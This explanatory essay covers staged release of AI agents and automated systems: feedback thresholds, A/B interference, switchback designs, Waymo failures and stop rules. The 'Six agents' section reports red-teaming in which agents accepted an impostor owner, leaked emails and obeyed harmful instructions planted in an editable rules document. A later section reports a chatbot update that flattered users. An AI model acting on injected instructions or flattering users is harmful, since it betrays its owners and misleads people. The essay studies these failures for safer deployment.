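The last column could serve as a warning, because 1/amplification equals 1 − 1.25s and so falls in a straight line as s increases. An operator who measures 1/amplification at several stages can extend the line to see where it reaches zero.

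Noise makes this difficult at the small shares where it would be most useful. Suppose each measurement of 1/amplification has a standard error of 0.02. The line has to start at 1, since there is no added feedback without the new agents. With a single measurement at a 5 per cent share, the 95 per cent range for the critical share runs from 49 to about 215 per cent. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the operator can't tell whether even a full release would reach the limit. A single measurement at a 20 per cent share narrows the range to between 69 and 95 per cent. If ordinary news moves the price by about 1 per cent during each test, the operator needs about 1,900 test sales to get a standard error of 0.02 at a 5 per cent share.

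The operator can still use the measurement at 20 per cent to choose the next step. If the market can tolerate shocks twice as large, the share can rise to about 35 per cent, based on the steepest line consistent with the data. A rollout plan might well jump from 20 to 50 per cent, which would be too much.

The straight line is also an assumption. If agents react mainly to one another, the feedback might grow with the square of their share. If g = 1.56s², for example, g also reaches 1 at a share of about 80 per cent, but amplification at 20 per cent is only 1.07. A line drawn from that measurement reaches zero at a share of about 320 per cent, and a line through the results at 20 and 50 per cent reaches it at 106 per cent. In both cases the operator would wrongly conclude that full release was safe.

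Some measurements give no warning, however precise they are. In the polling example, the number of refusals stays at zero up to the limit, so recovery time after a short planned outage is a much better measure.

### When the two groups affect each other

Companies usually evaluate a small release with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with everyone else. The comparison is reliable only if one user's version doesn't affect another user's results, but in a shared market it often does.

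Suppose 40 agents each send 25 requests a second to the server that can answer 1,000 a second, so every request is answered. A developer writes a version that sends every request twice and gives it to half of the agents in an A/B test. The server now receives 1,500 messages a second and answers 1,000 of them at random. The old agents get answers to 67 per cent of their requests. The new ones get answers to 89 per cent, because a request fails only if both copies do, so the new version clearly wins the test. After a full release, the server receives 2,000 messages a second, and every agent gets answers to 75 per cent of its requests, down from 100 per cent before the change.

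*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error on the rental site Airbnb. The site raised the fees of some hosts. Guests who avoid a more expensive listing may book a cheaper one nearby, so comparing the two groups counts that booking twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. An ordinary A/B test indicated a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. When the researchers gave whole groups of similar listings the same fee, the estimated loss was about 20 per cent smaller.

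This method is called cluster randomisation. It leaves fewer independent units to compare, which makes the results less precise, and the clusters are rarely completely separate. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, report that an earlier method at LinkedIn left about 30 per cent of the connections between creators and viewers crossing from one group to the other. Dropping the worst-affected creators removed 85 per cent of creators but lowered the figure by only 1.3 percentage points. A new algorithm that reassigned the creators' viewers brought it below 10 per cent.

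Clusters are also better for finding systemic failures. If an operator gives the new agents to 1 per cent of users spread across a country, the agents' share is 1 per cent everywhere. Giving them instead to everyone in one fairly isolated town with 1 per cent of the users raises their share there to 100 per cent, so strong feedback can appear. Limits that depend on the total number of agents will still not appear, and a national stock exchange can't be divided into isolated clusters.

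If the operator can't divide the market, it can run a switchback experiment, in which the whole market switches at random between the old version and the new from one period to the next. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes the method as common on ride-hailing platforms and online marketplaces. The two versions never compete directly, but one period can affect the next. For example, a queue that builds up under the new agents will make the old ones look slow when they return.

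The usual remedy is to discard the data from just after each switch. In the model used in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), halving the error of a standard switchback takes at least eight times as much data, but only a little over four times as much if those periods are discarded. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb, because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. They are an even worse fit for studying a price crash, because the market may not recover before the next switch.

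A simulation can help to choose among these designs. *Limiting bias from test-control interference in online marketplace experiments* uses an agent-based model built on Airbnb data, where the true effect of a price change is known, to measure how close each design's estimate comes to that effect.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a closed trial. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

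The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The same agent accepted an impostor as its owner, though the impostor had only changed a display name and opened a new private channel. Several researchers had tried this kind of impersonation and failed before one found the version that worked, which is a good reason to have many testers.

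The failures between agents are more relevant here. A researcher persuaded one agent to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added harmful instructions. The agent followed them and, unprompted, shared the document with another agent. In a different test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost three cents at an illustrative $0.50 per million, so the cost is less worrying than the fact that nothing ended it.

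Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible and did not try to estimate how often they occur. In a later version of the paper, they add that their set-up ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, which is not meant for several users. The failure rate among owners who follow that advice could be much lower. Six agents are also too few to reveal effects that depend on population size. The trial was not completely closed, because one agent posted about a laboratory incident on the public network Moltbook.

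### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

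A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, so no result could have stopped the launch for that reason. The company also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update to all users on a Thursday and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it could not undo what people had already done on the updated model's advice. Releasing the update to 5 per cent of users for the first week would have kept it from most people during that time, although complaints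 would also have arrived more slowly.

The harm did not depend on how users or agents affected one another, so this was not a systemic failure, but it shows how a staged release can fail even in the simpler case. OpenAI has since added flattery to its release checks, and it now allows expert judgement to block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Waymo in a blackout and on the freeway

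Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has expanded in stages for years. According to Automotive Fleet, it planned in 2018 to start driverless tests in a limited territory and expand that territory as confidence grew. Two of its failures since then require different kinds of tests.

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve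 if the company treats each car as independent.

This failure resembles the polling example. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and an outage produces 90. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. Half as many cars would produce 45 requests a minute and no queue, so an earlier, smaller stage of the rollout would not have revealed the problem. A simple simulation with the current number of cars could have revealed it, provided somebody had thought of a citywide blackout.

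The second failure occurred on freeways, where Waymo had been running driverless cars in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides in every state. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the cars kept running on city streets.

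Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. The regulator says that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. A gradual return limits the harm, but it tests a repair only if the cars encounter the situation that caused the earlier incidents. Waymo would therefore learn more by tracking how many construction zones its cars encounter than how many weeks they have been back on freeways. To show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong, it needs about 3,000 encounters without an error.

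Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. This record is consistent with the ban, because an average over all roads can hide a fault on one kind of road. The researcher Bryan Reimer also told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so some of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

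### Stop rules

A stop rule states what the operator measures, which value ends the release, who or what ends it, and how fast. The alarm has to go off well before the loss becomes intolerable, because stopping takes time. If losses double every hour and the operator needs three hours to notice, decide and act, the final loss is eight times the loss that set off the alarm. An operator who can tolerate a loss of $80,000 therefore has to set the alarm at $10,000.

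If alarms are too sensitive, staff may start to ignore them. An hourly check with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm will produce about seven false alarms in a four-week stage. One solution is to freeze the release at its present size after a first alarm and require a second measurement before the operator withdraws the agents.

Someone outside the company may also need the power to stop it. California's new rules let emergency officials order a company to direct its driverless vehicles out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Inside the company, Reid and colleagues want the people who review agents' actions to have the authority to halt an agent, remove its tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect. They also suggest testing whether reviewers catch known errors slipped into their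 work.

Stopping the agents can also cause harm. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back in waves, because a simultaneous return would have blocked the streets again. Trading agents that all close their positions at once could start the crash that the stopping rule was supposed to prevent. The operator should simulate the stop at the scale of the next rollout stage and practise it for real at the current one.

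### Correcting the simulation between stages

Before each stage, the operator can record the simulation's prediction and then compare it with the measurements. Suppose the simulation used g = 0.8s, which implies an amplification of 1.19 at a 20 per cent share and no collapse even at 100 per cent. If the measured amplification is 1.33, the coefficient should be about 1.25 instead of 0.8, and with that correction the simulated market collapses at an 80 per cent share.

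The operator should correct the simulated behaviour as well as the number. The logs may show that agents sell more than the builder assumed, or that human buyers withdraw when they recognise an agent's orders. Either would explain the result at 20 per cent, but their effects at 50 per cent could be very different. The operator should then run the simulation again for the next share and write down a new prediction.

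Data from early stages are also biased. The first customers to use an agent may be more careful than later ones and watch it more closely. If an owner replaces the agent's model between stages, the operator needs to repeat the earlier measurement.

### Choosing where to look for a failure

For each failure on the tester's list, the following steps help to decide how much to learn from simulation and how much from release.

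1. Ask whether the operator can undo the harm. If an agent can make payments that nobody can recall, a limit on their size should be in place before the first live stage.
2. Compare the speed of the harm with the time it takes to stop. When the harm is faster, a person watching a screen is no protection, and the operator needs an automatic limit that has already worked in a sandbox.
3. Work out whether the failure depends on the number or share of agents. If it does, simulate the full size first, then release to an isolated cluster if there is one, and widen in steps based on measured feedback.
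4. Check how well the simulator predicted the previous stage. After a poor prediction, the next step should be smaller, or wait until the operator has found the cause.

| Failure | Can the operator undo it? | Speed | Depends on scale? | Can a simulator reproduce it? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many agents overload a server | Mostly | Seconds | Yes | Yes | Simulation at full size |
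| Cars wait for confirmation in a blackout | Not the delays | Minutes | Yes | The queue, yes | Simulation at full fleet size |
| Cars enter construction zones | Not an injury | Seconds | Hardly | Partly | Track tests, then roads with a safety driver |
| A chatbot flatters its users | Only the version | Days | No | Partly | Specific tests, then volunteers |
| Agents' selling deepens a crash | No | Minutes | Yes | Poorly | Simulation, with a cap on market share |

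The last row is the hardest case because a small release cannot show the failure, a large one could cause it, and nobody can validate the simulator under those conditions. An operator can still cap the agents' share well below the lowest plausible limit, or weaken the feedback by giving agents different selling thresholds. If neither is possible, the operator has no good grounds for a full release, even if the early stages went smoothly.

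### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to encounter a robotaxi. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, announced a lawsuit against California's rules for driverless heavy trucks (Teamsters, 2026). It wants public input and a thorough study of the consequences before the state allows these trucks on its roads. The union also has jobs to protect, but the objection doesn't depend on that, because companies gain from the test while strangers bear part of the risk.

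Defenders of staged release usually reply that some failures appear only in real use, so the public takes part in the test either way, and releasing in stages exposes fewer people. If Waymo's crash figures are right, delay also leads to more deaths. This argument is fairly strong for the careful staged release of a product that has already done well in simulation and closed trials. It is much weaker when a company could have found the fault in a sandbox but released early to save money. A robotaxi's record on city streets also can't justify a test of heavy trucks.

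The operator of an agent market can do more to obtain consent than a car company. It can recruit volunteers for the first live stages, as OpenAI now plans to do before some launches, and tell other traders when they are dealing with a new agent. It can also promise to compensate anyone who loses money because of the test. Compensation matters most in a cluster release, which concentrates the risk on a single town to spare the rest of the country. The operator should ask for that town's consent before the release and choose a different town for the next one.
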